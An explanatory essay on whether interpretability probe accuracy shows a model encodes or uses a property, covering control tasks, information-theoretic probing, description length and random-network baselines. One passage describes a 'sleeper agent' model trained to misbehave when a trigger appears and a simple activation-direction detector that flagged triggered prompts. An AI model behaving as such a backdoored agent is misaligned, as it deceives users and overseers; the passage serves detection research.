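# Whether probe accuracy shows that an interpretability method has recovered a model's hidden property

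## What a probe is and what its accuracy is taken to show

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many intermediate calculations, which produce long lists of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers stand for and what part they play in the output. One of their most widely used tools is the probe, a small classifier or regression that they train to predict some property from the numbers without changing the network. When the probe predicts well, researchers commonly report that the network "represents" or "encodes" the property.

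A probe with high accuracy may have recovered a model's hidden property, but the accuracy can also come from an imbalanced dataset or from information that even an untrained network would pass along. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the network uses the property.

### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. An activation is the vector of numbers that a given layer computes for a given input. These vectors are long. In Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, the main channel between layers holds over 10,000 numbers per token, according to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025).

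Suppose someone wants to know whether a middle layer carries the part of speech of each word. For the sentence "The cat meows for dinner", an example from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a successful probe would output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. The work goes like this:

1. Choose the property and list its possible values.
2. Collect a few thousand sentences and label every word.
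3. Run the sentences through the network and record the activation at the chosen layer for each word.
4. Fit the probe on one part of the data, so that it predicts labels from activations.
5. Score it on the rest, the held-out part, which it has not seen.

If the property belongs to a whole sentence, the researcher has to pick one token's activation or average the activations of all the tokens, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researcher also has to choose a layer. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes two common practices: using the middle layers, on the theory that they are richest, or trying every layer. Choosing the best layer on the same data used for the final score will inflate that score.

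The most common probe is linear. For an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ it computes

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row for each possible label, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. For a yes-or-no property the whole thing comes down to one direction $w$ in the space of activations: the probe answers yes when $w \cdot h_\ell + b$ is above zero. To predict a quantity and not a category, one drops the softmax. Some researchers use small multi-layer networks as probes instead, which can pick up properties that no straight-line rule separates, at the price of doing more of the work themselves.

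The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), though others had trained classifiers on word vectors in 2015 without using the name. Alain and Bengio worked on image recognition and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error of probes trained to identify the object in a picture fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

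When probe accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the information about the object has been rearranged into a form the probe can use more easily. Each layer receives the image only through the layer before it, so by the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, no layer can hold more information about the object than the raw pixels did. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a person who has to run from a lion. A dump of raw computer code may contain more information than a small photograph, but only the photograph helps that person. Similarly, a property can be fully present in the activations even if a linear probe can't predict it, so "decodable" always means predictable from the activations by a probe of some stated kind.

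### Reading the number

Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that the probe labels correctly. In *Probing Classifiers* (2022), a survey of the method's problems, Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which is impossible to tell from the number alone.

Suppose that 120 of 1,000 held-out sentences have the property and 880 lack it. A "probe" that ignores the activations and always answers no is 88% accurate. A real probe with 90% accuracy improves on that by two of a possible twelve percentage points, and its accuracy doesn't show how well it detects the property. It could correctly classify 30 of the 120 positive sentences and 870 of the 880 negative ones, or 108 of the positives and 792 of the negatives, and get 900 right either way. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two groups, would be 62% in the first case and 90% in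 the second, compared with 50% for the constant guess. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports balanced accuracy for its probes.

For quantities, such as the position of an object in a picture, the usual score is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the true value, $\hat{z}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{z}$ is the average of the true values. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. R² can fall below zero on held-out data. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), comparison probes that could succeed only by memorising scored below zero throughout training, because the test set contained none of the word sequences they had trained on.

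Detectors usually come with an AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big)$$

with ties counting half. If three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four negative ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, then the positive case wins in 9 of the 12 possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. A constant guess gets 0.5 however lopsided the data, which cures the problem of the 88%.

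A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when positives are rare. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 may, at a threshold that catches 95% of positives, also flag 5% of negatives. If one input in a thousand is positive, it raises more than fifty false alarms for every true one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with a similar score, tested on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector was a single direction, the average activation after the answer "yes" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" minus the average after "no". It picked out the triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

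### Features of the input and facts about the model

The hidden property that a method is meant to find can be one of two kinds. One kind is a feature of the input, such as part of speech. Part of speech changes from word to word, so the probe has plenty of contrasting cases to learn from, and a linguist can label it without looking at the network. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding limits her account of representation to properties of this kind.

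Other claims are about the model itself, such as that it decides by a certain rule, pursues a certain objective or believes a certain statement. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, builds such a property into a model. It generates a small random decision tree, trains a language model to follow it, and tests whether an investigator with interpretability tools can predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Because the rule is the same for every input, the model's activations can't be divided into examples with and without the rule, which an ordinary probe would need for training. The investigator has to either bring in other models for contrast or probe for the input features that the rule would use and infer the rule from those.

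Belief doesn't fit neatly into either category. Chalmers discusses a network that other researchers trained on Othello, whose activations let a probe tell whether a black tile lies on a given square. The tile's position follows from the moves played so far, so it is a feature of the input and its labels are easy to get. He still treats the result as something like a belief about the board, largely because altering the activation changed the network's moves to suit the altered board. Labels are much harder to get outside simple settings like this, and he sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals, since nobody has independent information about what a model's goals are.

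### Four claims that one score may support

A paper that reports 95% probe accuracy may be making any of these claims, and the wording often leaves it unclear which.

1. The property is decodable. This needs a held-out score well above the constant guess, and some check, such as a control task with randomly assigned labels, that the probe did not simply memorise.
2. Training put the property there, beyond what the input and the architecture supply. This needs a comparison with a null model, for example the same network with random weights, and with a classifier that gets only the words.
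3. The model uses the property. This needs an intervention: change the activation on purpose and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts.
4. The property is the correct description of what the model has, and not a correlate of it. This needs cases in which the rival descriptions come apart, and some reason to think that the evidence leaves only one candidate standing.

Claims further down the list need evidence that is harder to get, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A model may well use a property that its input already supplied, in which case the claim about use is true even though the claim about training is false.

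Early work on probes already showed that a probe can do well on an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers cut probe error from 8% to 2% before any training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a stronger result from a simulation in which the two underlying quantities were known. A linear probe recovered both with an R² close to 1 from a random, untrained network with a layer about 100 units wide. The paper criticises the habit of calling a quantity "represented" once R² is high, and the result is decisive against that habit because training contributed nothing to the high R².

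*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate the gap between decoding and use. If activations at some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may carry some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, and the probe would score just as well. An intervention at the probed layer could show that changing the activations changes refusal on the prompts tested. That would identify one way to change the behaviour, which need not be the mechanism the model ordinarily relies on.

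Early work often failed to separate different claims about what a probe's score shows. Belinkov collects phrases in which a good score shows the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, terms that were seldom defined. Some authors also took a good score to show how the model does its job. An influential argument about BERT, a 2018 language model, held that the model must process grammar before meaning because probes for grammar did best at earlier layers than probes for meaning did. This argument drew a conclusion about how the model uses information from evidence about where probes could decode it. Several early papers also concluded from a failed probe that the information was missing, whereas *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes only that a linear probe could not recover it well.

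Harding's criteria give "represents" a more precise meaning. A pattern of activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the third criterion. If a model can misrepresent a property, the most accurate probe is not necessarily the one that best reports the model's state. In one of Harding's examples, a model classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the suggested explanation is that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, a probe that reads the model faithfully will output "verb" and be scored as wrong.

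By 2026, reviewers mostly agree on the modest reading. Zhang and colleagues treat probing as a way to shortlist parts of a network for later intervention. Barez and colleagues accept it for showing that information is present, comparing layers and suggesting hypotheses, but not for concluding that a model uses a property or for judging whether a model is safe. They make an apparent exception in defending the sleeper-agent detector, arguing that decodability is enough because a detector only has to go off at the right time, whatever the mechanism. That seems right, but the detector must also keep working on inputs unlike those it was tested on, and the 99% figure does not measure that.

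### Other methods with similar scores

The same is true of other interpretability methods. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few units from a very large set, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. Researchers score it by how well it rebuilds the original activation. Attribution methods assign each input word or internal component a number for its contribution to an output, often by calculating how fast the output changes as that part changes. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the part that produces a behaviour. Researchers score it by its faithfulness, meaning how closely its outputs match the whole network's when everything outside the circuit is replaced.

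A high score can also fall short of supporting the claim here, because many different sets of units may rebuild the activations equally well, and a second circuit may match the behaviour as closely as the first. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the kind of evidence behind each. About half the claims were open to a stronger reading than the evidence supported. That count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" in a strong causal sense, which not every author intends, and the researchers blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings.

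## Separating what the model encodes from what the probe learns

A probe is a trained classifier, and a flexible one can learn to compute a property that the network doesn't compute. Similarly, a neural network can learn to recognise dogs in photographs, but that doesn't mean the camera recognised them. Stanford NLP's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses a similar comparison to explain how a probe's score can mislead. A language model's activations usually encode the identity of the current word. If a probe can identify the word, it can store the word's usual part of speech in its own weights and score well even if the network doesn't distinguish nouns from verbs.

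The post illustrates this with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. Suppose the network's internal code has one symbol for Q and a single shared symbol for R and S. A probe that received only these symbols would confuse R with S, and its mistakes would correctly show that the network doesn't distinguish them. Real activations also encode word identity, so the probe can learn from its training labels which words are R and which are S. It then stops confusing them, even though the network hasn't changed.

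### Random labels as a test of memorisation

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task keeps the sentences, the activations and the set of possible labels, but replaces the real labels with random ones. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 tags at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Cat" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence and "dinner" a determiner. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that both tasks had a similar mix.

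No network can have learned this assignment during its own training, because the researchers invented it afterwards. The probe can learn it only by recognising each word and memorising the tag. It has no way to do that for words missing from its training data, so the highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

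$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two context-sensitive layers above a layer of plain word vectors. They compared a linear probe with probes that had one or two hidden layers, all trained on about 40,000 English sentences. The results below are for part of speech on ELMo's first context-sensitive layer.

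| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing a linear probe with one that had 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably widen the gap between the two accuracies. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did widen it, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

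Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Control-task accuracy measures how much the probe could have memorised, but on the real task the probe may have had an easier way to predict the labels than memorising them. The subtraction can't distinguish these cases, so a selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that only 4.5 points of the accuracy came from the network.

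Their other task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, shows why low selectivity doesn't settle whether a model encodes a property. For the control version, the researchers randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. A bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. But it beat the bilinear probe by over three points on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that ELMo may encode some grammatical information in a form that the bilinear probe can't use.

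Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second. The linear probe was too, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). One possible explanation is that words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe exploited this. With an untrained network in place of ELMo's upper layers, the probe's accuracy was 96.3%, close to its accuracy on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. According to the Stanford NLP post, the figures are consistent with the probe exploiting word identity but don't confirm it.

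Control tasks of this kind work best for properties of single words. Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. Most sentences occur only once, so a probe that learns random labels for the training sentences can't use them on the test set.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the contrast between a network that encodes a property and a probe that learns it. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

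$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the label, roughly the average number of bits needed to communicate it, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the entropy that remains once the activation is known. For English parts of speech, the estimated entropy was 3.61 bits without the activations of multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages, and 0.23 bits with them.

Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$ exactly. What a researcher can measure is the probe's cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, its average loss on held-out data, which is low when the probe gives high probability to the right labels. Apart from sampling error, this loss never falls below the true uncertainty, so

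$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The gap between the two sides is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A probe can therefore understate the information by predicting poorly, but it can't overstate it. The best probe is the one that predicts best, however complex it is. "The probe learned the task" is then no longer a competing explanation, because a probe can't learn to predict labels from activations that hold no information about them.

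The argument goes further once the input comes in. Activations are a function $f$ of the sentence $S$, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S)$$

If different sentences always produce different activations, one could in principle reconstruct each sentence from its activations, so the activations contain just as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this is the case for BERT, because two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same vectors. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, or an encrypted copy of the text.

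If "encoding" means containing information, then every network that gives different sentences different activations encodes every property of its input, and all such networks do so to the same degree. A perfect probe would measure how far English sentences determine their parts of speech, which is a fact about English. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion and call the search for syntax in such activations "nonsensical" under their definition. The mathematics is sound, given the assumption that activations are distinct. But people who say that BERT encodes part of speech mean that BERT has done something, and mutual information can't measure that.

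Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The ideal solution is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of how people learn words. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their flexible probe often tagged names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, an error the linear probe made much less often. They suspected that the flexible probe was combining signals that the network keeps separate. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the flexible probe made fewer errors overall. Both observations are correct, but Hewitt and Liang's bears on whether the extracted categories are ELMo's own, while Pimentel and colleagues' bears on how much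 one can extract from ELMo.

### Two ways to subtract a baseline

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, but they built it by degrading the activations instead of scrambling the labels. Their control function $c$ replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, the same in every context. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" estimates how much more information multilingual BERT carries about a label than fastText, whose word vectors ignore context, by taking the difference in loss between a probe trained on each. It covers eleven languages. For part of speech, the estimated gain from BERT was positive in only five languages, and the largest was 8.8% of the label's entropy, in Korean. For the harder task of labelling the grammatical relation between two words, the gain was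 positive in all eleven, but at most 12%.

In the other six languages, the estimated gain for part of speech was negative, as low as −4.2% in Turkish. The true gain can't be negative, because throwing away context can't add information. Pimentel and colleagues explain that with limited training data, their probes got closer to the best possible prediction from fastText than from BERT. So an experiment designed to measure the amount of information partly measured how easily a probe could extract it.

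Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two camps. They rearranged the probe's loss as

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$$

where $p$ stands for the true probabilities and $q$ for the probe's. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a well-fitted probe, which they take to support Hewitt and Liang's distinction. The support is limited, because a better fit brings the estimate closer to the true information and never beyond it.

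They then showed that selectivity, when measured in loss rather than accuracy, has nearly the same error as the gain. Up to a constant, both errors equal the probe's KL divergence on the real task minus its KL divergence on the control task. The two criteria should therefore favour the same probes. However, they derived this by treating the random labels as independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, and the activations encode the word, which is why a probe could predict 93% of the labels. The equivalence therefore holds more for an idealised control task than for Hewitt and Liang's.

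Zhu and Rudzicz also scored over 10,000 probe configurations by each criterion. The rank correlations between the two criteria, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation, were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They still report that the results "highly agree", because the correlation is just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18, when one keeps the same control and switches from accuracy to loss. That shows how unstable all these rankings are. The correlations don't support the claim, repeated in Belinkov's survey, that the criteria are almost equivalent in practice. The criteria agree better on rules of thumb, since both generally favour small probes, though not always the smallest, and a little weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

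### Counting the effort

The natural reply to the information-theoretic objection is that networks differ in how easy they make a property to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrated this point with a photograph of a lion. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reply and urge others to make it precise. They note that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure of ease, because a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if it is wide enough.

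*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure based on message length. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The better the activations predict the labels, the shorter her message. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message length also has to include the bits needed to convey it.

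Their online code does this without sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's design, its training procedure and its random seed.

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any help from a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels.
2. Both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block. A label to which it gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes expensive.
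4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

If there are $m$ blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$ and the first holds $n_1$ labels, the total length in bits is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is an activation, $y_i$ its label, and $q_j$ the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$.

Suppose there are 800 yes-or-no labels, and that probes on two layers, A and B, both reach 95% held-out accuracy after training on all of them. By accuracy the layers are tied. The online code also registers how the probes did along the way:

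| Labels sent | Labels trained on | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, bits | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.15 | 60 | 0.50 | 200 |
| Total | | | 240 | | 560 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. A probe on layer A cuts that by 70% and a probe on layer B cuts it by 30%, because the layer A probe learned the pattern after a hundred examples while the layer B probe needed several hundred.

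Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, using the unselective probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's plain word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, but the random tags needed a longer code, 302 kilobits against 173. On the first context-sensitive layer, the code lengths were 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. They also tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the code for the random tags was never shorter.

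A second version, the variational code, includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and prunes units that add more length than they save. On the first context-sensitive layer, this reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones, counting only units that feed the next layer. Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitable probe size by hand, whereas here training determines it. The two codes also gave similar results, which suggests that needing few examples and needing a small probe reflect the same regularity in the activations.

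Code length doesn't settle which ELMo layer is better for part of speech. The real tags took 96 kilobits on the first layer and 115 on the second, which favours the first. But random tags took 419 kilobits more than real ones on the first layer and 602 more on the second, and that difference favours the second layer, as selectivity did. The choice depends on whether easy access to word identity should count as an advantage. Code length still depends on the type of probe and the dataset, as Belinkov notes, so it measures how easily a given kind of probe learns the tags.

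### Choosing between a simple and a flexible probe

The right probe depends on the claim. To show that activations hold no trace of a user's age, researchers should use the strongest probe available, because a weak one could miss information that is there. Pimentel and colleagues make this argument, and it is convincing for claims of absence. But researchers should restrict the probe if they want to show that the network has put a property into a readable form, because a large probe might have learned to compute the property itself.

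Restricting the probe too much, or in the wrong way, can hide the property, as the bilinear probe's lower score on grammar suggests. Belinkov describes a later proposal by Pimentel and co-authors to report accuracy across a range of probe complexities instead of defending a single choice. This seems the best approach. A property that a 10-unit probe predicts almost as well as a 1,000-unit probe supports a stronger claim than a property that only the larger probe can find, and a single accuracy score can't distinguish the two cases.

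### Correct sums behind wrong answers

The problem is most serious when a probe finds something that the model failed to produce. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The model got about 1% of roughly 320,000 sums wrong, almost always in the hundreds digit. The researchers took 800 sums, split evenly between right and wrong answers, and trained probes on the activation at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.

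In the last few layers, the probes were about 92% accurate at predicting the hundreds digit the model was about to write. Probes trained to predict the *correct* digit also exceeded 90%, even though the model got half of these sums wrong. A probe that only copied the model's answer would have scored about 50%. To reach 90% on a test set split evenly between sums the model got right and wrong, a probe has to find the correct digit in at least four out of five of the sums the model got wrong.

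The model may have worked out the right answer and failed to write it down, or the probe may have read the two numbers and added them itself. To find out which, Sun and colleagues trained probes with 512 hidden units on layer 5 of the model's 26. These probes read the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct answer became readable only much deeper in the network. The researchers reasoned that if the probes could add, they should have succeeded wherever the numbers were available. *The Validation Gap* (2025), which traced arithmetic through four small language models, is consistent with this, since it found that the models did most of their calculation in the higher layers.

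The test makes it unlikely that the probe did the whole sum, especially with only 560 training examples, but the probe may still have finished a sum the model had half done. A deep layer might hold the total of the two hundreds digits along with a faint signal about whether to carry a one, and a probe trained on correct answers could learn to weigh that signal better than the model does. Probing layer 5 can't settle this, because the half-finished sum may not exist there yet. Sun and colleagues lean towards a similar view, that the probes "refine partial, noisy information about the result". If so, the claim that the model had the right answer all along is too strong.

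Another of their results is better evidence that the probe isn't doing the addition itself. A probe with no hidden units, which read the digit as an angle from two directions in the activations, did about as well as the 512-unit probe in the deep layers. This simpler probe has far less capacity to do arithmetic itself.

The probes also had some practical use. Error detectors trained on the bare sums were about 85% accurate on word problems where the model wrote out each step as an equation. This is evidence against the probes having merely memorised quirks of the training set, though a probe that had learned to add might transfer just as well. When a detector flagged a step and the researchers asked the model to redo it, the model corrected at most 11.8% of 178 real errors. It might have corrected more if it had the correct answer ready.

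Sun and colleagues ran no control task, though one would be easy to build. Two three-digit numbers that sum to less than 1,000 have only 36 possible ordered pairs of hundreds digits. One could assign each pair a random digit as its label and train the same probes on the same deep layers to predict it. If a probe learned these random labels, it could combine the two numbers by itself, and its success on the real sums would be weaker evidence that the model encodes them. If it failed on the random labels but still predicted the real sums, it would be much harder to argue that the probe was doing the addition.

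## Choosing a baseline for the score

A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself, but a score can also be high for other reasons when the method hasn't recovered the hidden property, and each needs its own baseline. One label may be far more common than the rest, the words of the text may be enough to predict the label, or the label might be predictable from the activations of any network with the same architecture.

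Two of the baselines below depend on the distinction between a language model's embeddings and its blocks. An embedding is the stored vector that the model looks up for each input token, and the blocks are the stacked layers that then process these vectors. Training adjusts both, and a researcher can replace either with random numbers.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a probe shows by beating it |
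|---|---|---|
| Majority class | How common each label is | The activations say something about the label |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the mix of labels | The score is not a fluke of fitting this probe to this much data |
| Text-only classifier | The words | The property is easier to predict from the activations than it was for that classifier |
| Network with random weights | The input and the architecture | Training made the property more decodable |
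| Trained embeddings, random blocks | The input, the architecture and the word vectors | Training the blocks made the property more decodable |

Shuffled labels follow no rule, unlike the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task, which a probe can memorise word by word. A probe trained on shuffled labels should therefore average no better than chance on held-out data, and the spread of its scores shows how much scores can vary by luck alone.

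The baselines also have no fixed order of difficulty. A probe can score higher than every random network and still score lower than a simple word count, because training may make a property easier to read from the activations but still harder to read there than in the text.

### A test against randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found spots in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In one of its own examples, a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative with better-than-chance accuracy.

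The paper proposes a Monte Carlo test, which builds up a picture of chance by drawing many random networks:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures the method's success, such as held-out probe accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. Call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Draw $B$ null models, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights $B$ times.
3. Run the entire method on each null model, including training a new probe, and record the statistic $T_{\text{null}}^{(b)}$.
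4. Count how many null models do at least as well as the trained network, and compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\{T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the trained network as one more draw. If the trained network were no different from the null models, it would be one of $B+1$ interchangeable networks, and its chance of scoring highest would be $1/(B+1)$. Without the added 1, a trained network that outscored all of five random networks would get a p-value of zero. Adding it ensures that, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value at or below 0.05 is at most 5% for any number of draws.

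With $B$ draws, the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. Correcting for tests on many layers would require even more draws.

Suppose a probe on a trained network is 84% accurate on a yes-or-no property with equal numbers of each answer. Probes on twenty random networks average 78%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a maximum of 83%. None reaches 84%, so the p-value is $\hat{p} = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, just below the usual 5% threshold. If one random network had reached 84%, the p-value would have been $2/21 \approx 0.095$. With 100 random networks, three could have reached 84% and the p-value would still have been $4/101 \approx 0.040$.

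The choice of baseline also changes the size of the effect. The probe scores 34 points above a constant guess but only 6 points, or 2.4 standard deviations, above the average for random networks, so most of the 34-point gain came from the input and the architecture.

The same formula works for other methods, with a circuit's faithfulness or another measure of fit as $T$, and for other null models. Shuffling the labels gives the ordinary permutation test. Randomising a single block isolates that block's contribution, and a partly trained copy of the model is a much harder baseline to beat than a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random, which takes little compute. But a linear probe on the rotated activations will score just as well as before, because rotating its weights to match undoes the change. Rotation is only informative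 for methods that depend on individual units, or for probes on later blocks, because those blocks receive input they weren't trained to handle.

None of these requires retraining the language model, so the test is practical even for large ones. The paper calls the test "a low bar". A probe that passes has outperformed random computation, but it would also pass if the trained network computed only a correlate of the property.

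### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe. It uses 100 null models for each kind and tenfold cross-validation, which holds out each tenth of the data in turn.

For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer. Every probe beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes trained on networks with random weights. This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence still reflects which words occurred, and words like "wonderful" and "dreadful" are enough to classify many reviews.

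BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew clearly in the later layers, though not enough to be significant. The sample was also only 1,000 sentences, which at 80% accuracy gives a sampling error of about 1.3 points and could hide a modest real gain.

The part-of-speech probes used individual words from 500 sentences. Their accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers did significantly better than the random networks. The effects were also much smaller when the baseline was random networks than when it was always guessing the most common tag. This agrees with Hewitt and Liang's result for ELMo with untrained upper layers.

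The place-name experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model. The probes predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activations on its name. This experiment used different null models, which kept Pythia's trained embeddings but had random blocks.

The raw embeddings gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than random guessing, so a probe could read a lot of geographic information before any block had processed the name. Passing the embeddings through random blocks reduced R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model did somewhat better than the random blocks, with a lead of about 25 standard deviations by the final layers.

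A lead of 25 standard deviations over the random networks is almost certainly real, but it needn't be large, because the random networks may all score nearly the same. The lead also doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. Random blocks damage the information that passes through them, so trained blocks that merely preserved the embeddings' geographic information would also beat them. To show that the trained blocks add spatial information, the researcher should compare their R² with the embeddings' 0.45, not only with the random blocks' 0.38.

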